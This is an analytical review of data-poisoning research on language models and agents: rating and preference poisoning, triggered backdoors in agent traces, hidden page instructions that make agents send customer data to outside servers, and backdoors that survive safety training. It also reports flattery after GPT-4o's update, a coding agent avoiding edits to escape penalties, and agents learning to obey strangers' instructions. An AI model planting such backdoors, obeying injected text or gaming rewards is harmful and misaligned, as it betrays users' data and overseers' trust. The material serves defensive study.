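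Much of the attack's weakness comes from the limits on the attacker. Hillel and colleagues removed those limits and put the plain questions straight into the training data, with false answers marked as good. With the same 2,000 examples and 10% poison, the model gave the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of free answers. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model states as fact, but an attacker who could only upvote and downvote could not make the change carry over from the odd prompt, which told the model to choose at random, to the ordinary question.

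Differences in training may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00002 and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. This casts doubt on the multiple-choice results, because a model trained at the higher rate might not have been able to write usable answers. The general-knowledge exam would not necessarily reveal this, as it is also multiple choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a KTO learning rate of 0.000005 for models of about this size, a twentieth of the rate in the multiple-choice experiments. Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates made poisoning easier, so a provider using a lower rate might see smaller effects.

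The insecure code may have been easier to plant because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model from one familiar behavior to another is easier than replacing its knowledge with something new. If so, ratings are better suited to making an existing fault more common than to spreading an invented fact. For example, a symptom checker that sometimes plays down headaches would be an easier target than one that never does.

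### Whether KTO and DPO are equally vulnerable

The invented-animal attack had a much smaller effect when Hillel and colleagues repeated it with DPO instead of KTO, although they describe the effects as comparable. The multiple-choice rate rose from 5% to 65% with KTO, but only to 11% with DPO. Their wording could also mean that the rate rose by 11 points with DPO, but that is still less than a fifth of the 60-point rise with KTO.

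In the open-ended test, the model trained with DPO produced the false statement 5% of the time, so the attack worked at least as well as it did under KTO, where it had almost no effect. But 5% is weak evidence, particularly without the rate at which the judge flags answers from a clean DPO model. The experiment gives some evidence that DPO is vulnerable to this attacker, but none that it is as vulnerable as KTO.

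The loss functions don't explain the gap. If anything, equal settings should have favoured the attack on DPO, because at the start of training a DPO pair pushes *s* in proportion to *β*/2, while two KTO ratings of the same answers together push it in proportion to *β*/4. This agrees with Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. Hillel and colleagues matched the settings as closely as they could and changed them only where DPO would otherwise have been unstable. If they lowered DPO's learning rate for that reason, the change could account for much of the gap.

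In KTO, an example has almost no effect when *r* is far from *z*₀ in either direction, because the curve is nearly flat there. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit with noisy feedback, since the label may be wrong when an answer is marked as good but the model has come to assign it a very low probability. But *r* starts at zero for honest and hostile ratings alike, so the flat parts of the curve offer no protection when training begins.

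Later experiments with DPO also found a gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. In an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs were meant to teach models to speak badly of artificial intelligence whenever it came up. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model.

### Attackers who control more of the comparison

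DPO offers little protection against an attacker who can write the answers. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this on 22 open models. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a company or a political subject, and added a trigger to the prompts. After DPO, mentions in response to the trigger rose by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost exactly as clean ones did.

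The attack's effect depended heavily on the trigger. Mentions of a car company by Llama-3-8B rose by 96.6 points when the trigger was a word that looked out of place in the conversation, but by only 5.6 points when it was a short everyday question. This is presumably because a common phrase already has a meaning that the poison must overcome.

In their second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of the pairs. The trigger then lowered a helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points, but a truthfulness score by only 2 to 20 points and an honesty score by at most 12. The weak results for facts in *LLM Hypnosis* may be part of the same pattern.

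Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share *r* from 0.01% to 5% and fitted curves to the frequency *f* of the planted mentions. For Llama-3-8B and the car company, the curve was

log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the curve suggests that small amounts are less alarming. It gives a frequency of about 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned and 4.5% when 3% is. That frequency grows more than fourfold with each additional percentage point, so most of the damage comes at the upper end. The growth cannot continue for long, because the formula would give a frequency above 100% when 5.2% of the data is poisoned.

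Their comparison of training methods gives a further reason to doubt that DPO itself made the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* weak. They poisoned Llama-2-7B by swapping answers and tested five methods, not including KTO. DPO was the most vulnerable, with an average drop of 30.0 points, and IPO was the most resistant, with a drop of 22.7. A method designed to cope with noisy labels did only slightly better than DPO, with a drop of 28.6.

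An attacker with the model's weights can do even more. Jian and Yang attacked models that answer questions about pictures by altering only the images in the data, leaving every prompt, answer and preference correct. They made changes too small for people to notice, calculated so that DPO would push the model towards the attacker's goal, such as mistaking one politician for another. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. This attack is much stronger than voting, but an attacker couldn't carry it out with upvotes and downvotes alone.

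### Two stages of training instead of one

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker closer to an ordinary user, a malicious annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. The annotator cannot write either answer. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by adding the trigger to existing comparisons and reversing their labels.

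The developer in the experiment first trained a reward model, which was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons lowered its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73% to 43% on prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor reached the language model only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

In the second stage, the reward model scores the answers, so the attacker no longer rates anything. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poison helps by making the corrupted reward model more confident and by giving the language model more prompts with the trigger, for which harmful answers get high scores. A narrower backdoor, limited to prompts about murder, needed 3%.

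OpenAI describes its process as reinforcement learning with many sources of reward, and users' ratings are only one of them. The results for KTO, where each vote trains the language model directly, may therefore overstate what the same votes would do to a commercial chatbot trained this way.

### Whether other people's votes dilute the poison

The test with 10,000 clean examples suggests that an attacker doesn't need more poisoned examples when the dataset is larger, but the theory of preference poisoning suggests the opposite. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen way of answering. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that analysis shows that this number grows in proportion to the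 size of the original dataset.

Yang, Xu and Lai studied an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, and their analysis helps to explain the disagreement. In their simplified model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Reversing one label under DPO then shifts the derivative of the total loss by a fixed amount, *β* times the difference between the two answers' features. The length of this shift is at most 2*β*. For training to end at the attacker's target, the reversals have to cancel the derivative *g* that the clean data produces there, so the attacker needs at least ‖*g*‖/(2*β*) reversals.

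Because *g* is a sum over the clean comparisons, it grows with the number of honest comparisons about the attacker's subject, as in the symptom checker's headache example. Comparisons about other subjects add little if the attacker wants the model to keep handling those subjects normally. The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* were general instructions, and presumably few were about the state of the stock market. The 73% result therefore does not show what would happen if thousands of honest users rated answers to the same question.

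However, honest votes might do little to counter the poison at first. By the earlier formula, a thumbs up for a true answer lowers the chance of the false one in proportion to *q*, which is tiny while the model almost always answers correctly. Users also can't vote down a false statement they haven't seen. Honest votes would help much only once the poisoned model had begun to give users the false answer. A company that retrains often would get those corrections sooner than one that releases a new model every few months.

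*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers could achieve the effect of an existing attack with fewer reversed labels. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features compared with the size of the dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses similar mathematics for a defence. The possible effect of reversing a label doesn't depend on which answer won, so a developer can calculate it in advance and leave out the comparisons where it would be greatest, though this also removes some honest data.

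### Ratings that changed ChatGPT without an attacker

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. User ratings had contributed to this change in behaviour. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

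Besides using the votes, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have played a part. The ratings came from a very large number of people with a common inclination, so the episode does not show that a small group could have had the same effect. A lone attacker would have had to outvote the other users or find a subject on which few of them voted.

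The episode shows that a harmful change can pass a large company's tests. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company noticed the problem within days because flattery appeared in all kinds of conversations. False statements about a single drug or company would reach far fewer users, most of whom would have no reason to complain.

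### Whether anyone has done this deliberately

Neither *LLM Hypnosis* nor OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update describe a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a production model through ratings. However, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, lists "feedback poisoning" through an application's rating feature as a threat. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about their attack, but they tested it only on open models, and commercial services may have safeguards they could not examine.

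The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 to imitate a young American on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating offensive remarks, and then producing its own. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The users influenced Tay through what they wrote to it, and Microsoft didn't mention ratings in its explanation. Tay is at best a loose precedent for poisoned fine-tuning, also because a chatbot can parrot a remark without any change to its model's weights.

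Votes alone would not prove an attack, since a vote for a wrong answer may come from an attacker, a joker or someone who believes the answer. The attack prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* are easier to spot than the votes because they spell out both possible answers and ask the model to choose between them at random. However, they would help a provider only if it had kept them.

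## Web and tool agents trained on poisoned recordings

The attacks described so far change what a model writes, but an agent also sends messages, changes records and moves between websites, and it may take many steps before anyone looks at the result. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether an outsider can plant a harmful action in an agent through the traces it learns from. In some experiments, the attacker supplies finished traces. In others, the attacker only edits a web page or a tool's output, and the developer's own teacher agent records the harmful action.

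### What an agent learns from a poisoned trace

An agent's policy *π_θ* gives each possible action a probability, depending on what the agent has seen and done so far. Supervised fine-tuning on a trace (*o*₁, *a*₁), …, (*o*_T, *a*_T) reduces

−log *π_θ*(*a*₁ | *o*₁) − log *π_θ*(*a*₂ | *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂) − … − log *π_θ*(*a*_T | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*_T)

This sum has terms only for the actions. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, describes this as the conventional method, in which user messages and tool outputs serve only as context. A student that trains on a recording of a malicious web page therefore learns to do what the teacher did after reading the page, rather than to write such pages.

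To plant a backdoor, the attacker changes one step of a genuine trace. The new observation *o*† looks harmless but contains the trigger *t*, and the new action *a*† is the harmful one. Training on enough of these traces should give the agent a policy with a backdoor:

*π*(*o*) = *π*†(*o*), the malicious policy, if *t* is in *o*, and *π*\*(*o*), the normal policy, otherwise

If one step in a 20-step trace is poisoned, the other 19 still train the agent to do its job. Poisoned traces can therefore make an agent more capable while also planting a backdoor.

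### From 80 poisoned traces to 100

Boisvert and colleagues used two standard tests for agents. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and using tools to look up or change orders. WebArena is a set of test websites where a browser agent carries out tasks such as finding the details of an order.

For τ-Bench, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-72B, a large open model, attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, and kept 4,000 traces in which it succeeded. In the poisoned traces, an innocuous notice appears among the customer data that a tool returns. The agent then sends the customer's details to an outside server and finishes the order as usual, so a developer who keeps only successful sessions would keep these traces too.

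The web data consisted of about 45,000 recorded steps from an existing collection. Boisvert and colleagues copied some of these steps, added to each copy a page element that the agent can read but a person cannot see, and replaced the agent's action with one that sends the user's request to a remote server. They then tested the trained agents on 115 new retail tasks and 165 web tasks, and counted how often an agent leaked data when the trigger was present.

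| Setting | Poisoned examples | Poison share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (τ-Bench) | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Tools (τ-Bench) | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Tools (τ-Bench) | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web (WebArena) | 225 | 0.5% | lowest count with any effect |
| Web (WebArena) | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In the logistic model of the symptom checker, each poisoned example raises the probability of the bad behaviour a little. A jump from 1% to 97% could still happen if the agent nearly always takes its most likely action. If training raises the probability of the harmful action from 40% to 60%, the agent goes from almost never taking it to almost always taking it.

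Counting an attack as successful if the agent leaks even once in a session may also steepen the curve. If an agent sees the trigger on ten pages and has a 20% chance of leaking each time, it leaks at least once in 89% of sessions (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Whatever the cause, a developer who tests an agent after each new batch of traces might see no sign of trouble until the attack works almost every time.

The web agent seems to need more poison than the tool agent, but it also trained for fewer passes. Boisvert and colleagues trained the tool agent on the retail traces five times and the web agent on its data twice. The tool agent was therefore exposed to poison up to 400 times with 80 poisoned traces and up to 500 times with 100. The web agent was exposed up to 450 times at its lowest effective count and up to 908 times with 454 poisoned examples. Measured by total exposures, the thresholds are fairly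 close, but this may be a coincidence because the batch sizes also differed.

These experiments do not show whether the count or the share of poisoned traces matters, because the amount of clean data stayed the same within each setting. The attack has a trigger, so the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the count matters more. Repeating the τ-Bench experiment with 40,000 clean traces would test this.

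### Ordinary tasks, larger models and a new domain

The table shows results on the retail tasks for four sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5. The sizes are in billions of parameters, and 5% poison means 200 traces.

| Model | Training data | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | no fine-tuning | 9.0% | – |
| 3B | clean traces | 36.8% | – |
| 3B | 5% poison | 33.0% | 47.0% |
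| 7B | no fine-tuning | 22.6% | – |
| 7B | clean traces | 41.7% | – |
| 7B | 5% poison | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14B | 5% poison | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32B | 5% poison | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The smallest model was the hardest to poison, and models larger than 7B were no safer than the 7B model. When 25% of the training data was poisoned, the 3B model also leaked data in 99.7% of tests.

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that poisoned agents complete ordinary tasks about as often as clean ones. That is roughly right, but poisoning may slightly lower the completion rate. The 7B model's drop from 41.7% to 35.4% is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. However, they tried three poison shares on both the 3B and the 7B model, and all six poisoned versions did worse than the clean model of the same size, by 2 to 7 points.

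A developer is unlikely to notice such a difference, because fine-tuning the 7B model on the poisoned collection still raises its task success from 22.6% to 35.4%. Later training, whether on clean data or to improve task success, did not remove the backdoor, and guardrail models flagged few of these poisoned examples.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested the retail agents on airline bookings, which did not appear in the poisoned data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 7B model leaked data in 82.1% of airline tests that contained the trigger, while the 3B model did so in 1.0%. In the larger model, at least, the harmful action was tied to the trigger and not just to the retail tasks.

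*Kerkoporta* gives some reason to doubt that every agent is this easy to poison without side effects. Its attacker targets coding agents that write out their reasoning, and adds a stage of reinforcement learning after the supervised poisoning to recover performance on clean tasks. The attacker runs the whole training process and distributes the finished model. Someone who only contributes traces could not add the reinforcement learning stage.

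### Triggers that read like ordinary text

For web agents, readable text was a much better trigger than a string of meaningless codes. With 5% of the training data poisoned and triggers of about 100 tokens, the readable trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the codes worked 8.4% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the codes' success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell to 11.4%. Trigger length had no consistent effect. A readable trigger of 500 tokens worked slightly less often than the 100-token one at 5% poison, but both worked every time at 25%.

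Fu and colleagues found the opposite with chat models, where an out-of-place word was a far more effective trigger than an everyday question. Their prompts were short, so an odd word stood out. Web pages are full of codes that an agent should ignore, which may be why adding a few more made a poor trigger.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also reports that an attack works better with an ordinary-looking trigger. The attacker poisons 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a command-line agent later runs a malicious command. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's own request, and 10% of the time when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. The triggers differed in both position and wording, so either or both could explain the gap.

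The same paper found that plain text stating the rule planted the backdoor more reliably than full transcripts of an agent following the rule. An attacker may therefore be able to influence an agent's actions without producing any transcripts, if the developer trains on enough ordinary text from outsiders.

### Misleading the teacher

For environment poisoning, Boisvert and colleagues write the poisoned observation as *o*† = (*o*, *t*, *j*), where *o* is the normal content of the page or tool output, *t* is the trigger and *j* is a set of hidden instructions. The attacker chooses *j* so that the teacher is likely to respond with the harmful action *a*†.

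On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools and used its output to instruct the teacher to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. 5% of the resulting training set was poisoned.

The web experiment collected traces by having hundreds of explorer agents with different personas browse the test sites. Llama-3.1-70B acted as the explorers and also processed their sessions. Every four steps, it summarized what an explorer had done and wrote a goal that would explain it. It then scored how well the steps fitted the goal, and only high-scoring sessions entered the training set. Poisoned sessions had to get through both the goal-writing and the scoring, and enough did to make up 2.3% of the training data.

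After fine-tuning, the tool agent followed the injected text in 100% of tests and the web agent in 91.7%. Their success on ordinary tasks also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

The attack could be mistaken for ordinary prompt injection because the test inputs contained the full injected text. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tested the student models on the same text before fine-tuning, and the attack worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning raised these rates, which ordinary prompt injection would not have done because it does not change the model's weights.

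The instructions *j* were still on the page during testing, so the experiment doesn't show that the trigger alone would cause the behaviour after environment poisoning. The direct attack suggests that it might, since its triggers contained no instructions.

Part of the increase may also come from fine-tuning in general. Before training, the web student completed fewer than 1% of its tasks, and an agent that can barely operate a browser will also fail at some of what an attacker asks it to do. A student trained on clean traces would be a fairer comparison.

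### How often a teacher would read the same page

An attacker who edits one page needs the teacher to visit it many times. This is plausible because agents' searches often lead to the same places. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that break a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. The study concerns what agents read and does not involve training.

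They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. Sites where anyone can post or edit, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that came up for two or more questions. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about comparing products. Repeated pages were most common for questions about cancelling a cable subscription and almost absent for questions about weight-loss supplements.

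Zhang and colleagues then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search excerpt for the most frequently retrieved editable page on each topic. They inserted the words by intercepting search results inside their own software, so no real page changed. The added words reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented name.

These figures don't apply to web searches in general, because the researchers chose topics on which people rely on community advice. Commercial systems also differ widely in how often they cite editable sites, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those by OpenAI's equivalent.

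Suppose the company behind the symptom checker wants to train an agent to find clinics, so it records a teacher doing 1,000 such tasks. A page of clinic reviews appears in 60% of the sessions. The teacher obeys hidden instructions on that page 20% of the time, and the company's filters keep 80% of the sessions in which it does. One edited page would then produce 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 96 poisoned traces, close to the 100 that were enough on τ-Bench.

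If the teacher obeys only 2% of the time, the number falls to about 10. A teacher that resists prompt injection therefore also protects the student. Limiting how many traces may include the same page would also help protect the student.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of an online forum about medical supplements reported that people were trying to plant text there for AI systems to find, and changed the forum's rules. These people presumably want to influence the answers AI systems give rather than the training of later models. But a developer who records an agent reading the forum could still collect the text as training data.

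### What the attacker still needs

The agents Boisvert and colleagues trained were small by current standards, and even the best completed only about half of its retail tasks. The test sites were also simpler than the live web, where pages change and moderators delete content. A stronger teacher might ignore the hidden instructions more often. But the results for the larger Qwen models give no reason to expect that a stronger student would resist poison already in its training data.

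The attack also depends on which actions the agent can take. The original WebArena agent had no command for sending data to an outside server, so Boisvert and colleagues added one. They consider it a natural action for web agents. The attack on the shop agent also relied on a tool that sends data to a web address. A developer can block this form of the attack by leaving out such tools or restricting them to approved addresses. Such limits are harder to impose on a coding agent, which usually needs a general-purpose command line.

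Boisvert and colleagues also tested a harmful action that needs only ordinary navigation: going to a website the attacker controls. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger made a web agent do this in 69% of tests. But the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, because leaving for the attacker's site interrupted its work. Leaking data is easier to hide because the agent can do it in one step and then continue its task.

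Finally, the trigger has to reach the agent again after training. On the web, an attacker can put it on any page the agent is likely to visit. In the shop, the trigger sat in the customer's record, so an attacker who wanted other customers' details would need a way to write to those customers' records.

### Agents that train while people use them

In these experiments, the developer records traces, trains the agent and then releases it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that trains a personal agent's weights while people are using it. After each action, a judge model scores the action +1, 0 or −1 based on what happened next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. The scoring is repeated several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the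 agent towards what it would have written with that hint. In simulations, agents adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

An attacker cannot give this system a finished trace, because the agent takes every action itself. The attacker has to get the agent to do something harmful and then get that action rewarded. Cursor's coding agent is similar. Jackson and colleagues say they retrain it every few hours partly so that nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

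If the harmful action earns +1 and anything else earns −1, the push towards it is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the agent takes it, as with upvotes. The untrained web student obeyed the injected text 41% of the time, and at that rate the push is 97% of its maximum. An injection that works some of the time is therefore a good starting point for an attacker who can also supply the approval.

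A tool's owner might not need a user account. The judge treats tool outputs as evidence of success, so an owner who writes those outputs could affect both what the agent does and how the judge scores it.

### Approval that teaches an agent to obey strangers

Agents can become easier to hijack even when nobody attacks their training. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used simulated users who asked an agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent when it did. The agent then learned from these sessions, either through OpenClaw-RL or by writing "skills", text instructions that it reads in later sessions.

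In the test, the user asked only for the contents or a summary of a new file or message, which contained a similar task written by an outsider. After 64 weight updates, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, carried out the outsider's task 46.5% of the time on average, up from 7.2%. The rate rose from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small. With written skills, the rate rose by 14 to 49 percentage points across the four models tested.

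The averages hide large differences between tasks. Before training, the Qwen model refused every injected request to message an unrelated colleague. After training, it complied with 77.5% of them but still refused every request in two of the other four tasks. On one task, GPT-OSS-120B's compliance rate rose from 27.5% to 75.0% within eight updates, a sudden change like the one on τ-Bench.

In every approved session, the user had asked the agent to do what the file said, so nothing in the training distinguished following a file at the user's request from following any file. Adding sessions in which the user praised the agent for reading out an ordinary file barely changed the success rate, from 35.8% to 35.0%. When the added files contained a task and the user praised the agent for not doing it, the rate fell to 5.8%. The researchers ran this comparison only with written skills, so the explanation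 is less certain for the agents whose weights changed.

The result supports the doubt about environment poisoning, since harmless training could also have caused some of the student's new obedience in that setting. But the sessions in this study were unusually uniform. Real users make more varied requests over months of use, and some would presumably object when an agent did something they had not asked for.

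Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, studied an attacker with only an ordinary account. In the system they attacked, one model reads 40 recorded sessions and writes a skill file for the agent. The attacker's requests led the agent to perform an extra action when a trigger was present, and to state this rule in the session record. When five of the 40 sessions were poisoned this way, the agent later followed the rule in 39.4% of tasks with the trigger.

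The rate rose to 51.7% when 20 of the 40 sessions came from the attacker and fell to 37.8% when all 40 did. As in the experiment with number lists, examples without the trigger helped the model learn when to apply the rule. The rate could not have gone much higher, because Luo and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent also completed correctly, and it completed about half. Five further rounds of learning from ordinary sessions did not remove the rule.

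An administrator can delete the rule from a skill file, just as they can from an agent's memory. Neither study shows a malicious user planting a backdoor in an agent's weights through live sessions. Wang, Liu and colleagues changed the weights, but their training involved no attacker. The attack that Luo and colleagues tested did not change the weights.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use has a safeguard that simulations lack, because users trying to get work done will complain when a model cheats. Cursor's agent once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The company noticed because the agent was making fewer edits overall.

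That safeguard depends on users seeing the problem. In one test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a small agent delivered the summary its user wanted in 97.5% of sessions after learning from feedback, up from 44.2%. The same agent also added someone to a chat channel without permission in 62.5% of sessions.

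## Why later alignment training often leaves the poison in place

After training a model on user data, a company can give it another round of alignment training before release. This often fails to remove a backdoor, for three reasons. Alignment training corrects a model mainly on prompts like those in the alignment data, which almost never contain the trigger. The reward may not measure the harm that the backdoor does. Attackers may also have supplied some of the alignment data.

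### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, who deliberately fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors. One backdoor made the model repeat a hateful sentence instead of answering whenever a certain tag came before the prompt. Another made it write code with security flaws. They then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training:

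- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Souly and colleagues report that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. They also report that supervised fine-tuning worked better than the other two methods, especially on small models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

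Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training once it is in a model. But they controlled the whole training process, so their experiment doesn't show that an outsider with a few hundred poisoned examples could plant an equally durable one.

### Alignment prompts rarely contain the trigger

Let *f* be the share of alignment prompts that contain the trigger. The alignment loss is an average over all prompts, so it splits into two parts:

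*L*(*θ*) = (1 − *f*) · *L*_without(*θ*) + *f* · *L*_with(*θ*)

Here *L*_without is the average loss on prompts without the trigger, and *L*_with is the average loss on prompts with it. The gradient, which collects the derivatives for all the weights and determines each training step, splits in the same way:

∇*L* = (1 − *f*) · ∇*L*_without + *f* · ∇*L*_with

The planted behaviour appears only on prompts with the trigger, so only the second term corrects it directly, and that term shrinks in proportion to *f*. If one prompt in 10 million contains the trigger, a set of 200,000 alignment prompts contains 0.02 triggered ones on average. It has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case the second term is missing from the training. The developer would need a billion prompts to expect 100 with the trigger.

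A trigger this rare can still do harm once people use the model. Cursor's suggestion model handled 400 million requests a day, and at that volume a trigger found in one of every 10 million requests would appear 40 times a day. An attacker who can add the trigger to the model's input doesn't have to wait for it to appear by chance.

The first term can still weaken a backdoor, because the model uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger. The logistic model of the symptom checker illustrates how slow this is. After 100 poisoned conversations, the checker gave the bad advice in 80% of urgent cases with the trigger phrase and 1% of those without it. Suppose the company now trains it on correct answers to urgent cases that don't contain the phrase. Each answer leaves the phrase's weight *w* unchanged and lowers *b*, the general tendency to give the bad advice, by 0.1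 × *p*. Since *p* starts at 1% and keeps falling, the first answer lowers *b* by only about 0.001, and each later one lowers it by less.

After about 9,000 of these conversations, the checker still gives the bad advice in 29% of urgent cases with the phrase. Reducing the rate to 5% takes about 75,000. If the correct answers are instead for urgent cases that contain the phrase, about 230 are enough to reach 5%, even if *b* stays the same, because each one lowers *w* by 0.1 × *p*, and *p* starts at 80%.

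### Testing the argument with and without triggers

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly. They planted eight backdoors in open models, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors made the models switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. They then trained the models for 20 more steps on ordinary web text.

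The backdoors worked as well as before when none of this text contained a trigger. But when 1% of the texts contained one of the triggers, followed by the text's normal continuation, that trigger's backdoor largely disappeared. Each step used 1,024 sequences, so if each sequence held one text, about 200 triggered texts were enough.

Twenty steps may be too few to show a backdoor slowly weakening. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took many more steps than the one before. The symptom checker's backdoor fades in a similar way. How fast Pythia's backdoor faded also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into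 the training data, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at first.

Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it harder to discover by accident, which would help an attacker. Right after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes made Pythia switch languages too. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the real trigger continued to work.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the clean training reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were ordinary instructions rather than refusals of harmful requests. In the symptom checker, unrelated conversations would not have changed *b*, so the logistic model underestimates how much unrelated training can weaken a backdoor in a real model.

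Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors eroded much less in agents. They fine-tuned backdoored agents on clean data. The tool-using agent trained on 70 traces of airline bookings and up to 4,930 general examples of tool use. The web agent trained on the originally poisoned dataset with all the poisoned examples removed. After thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the tool-using agent and 100% for the web agent.

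These backdoors may have been unusually strong, because the poison share was 50% for the tool-using agent and 25% for the web agent. The clean sets were also much smaller than the 100,000 examples that removed the backdoor from Llama. But few developers who fine-tune an existing model on their own task have 100,000 examples, so the agent experiment is closer to ordinary practice.

### A backdoor that survived a full training pipeline

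*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could remain in a finished command-line agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained each model on clean data using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first two stages included human-preferred answers from a public safety dataset, and the third rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks.

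The table shows how often the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command after each stage.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack counted as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. An agent with an 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would also score about 93%. The average rate per attempt can't have been much below 8%, though it may have been much higher.

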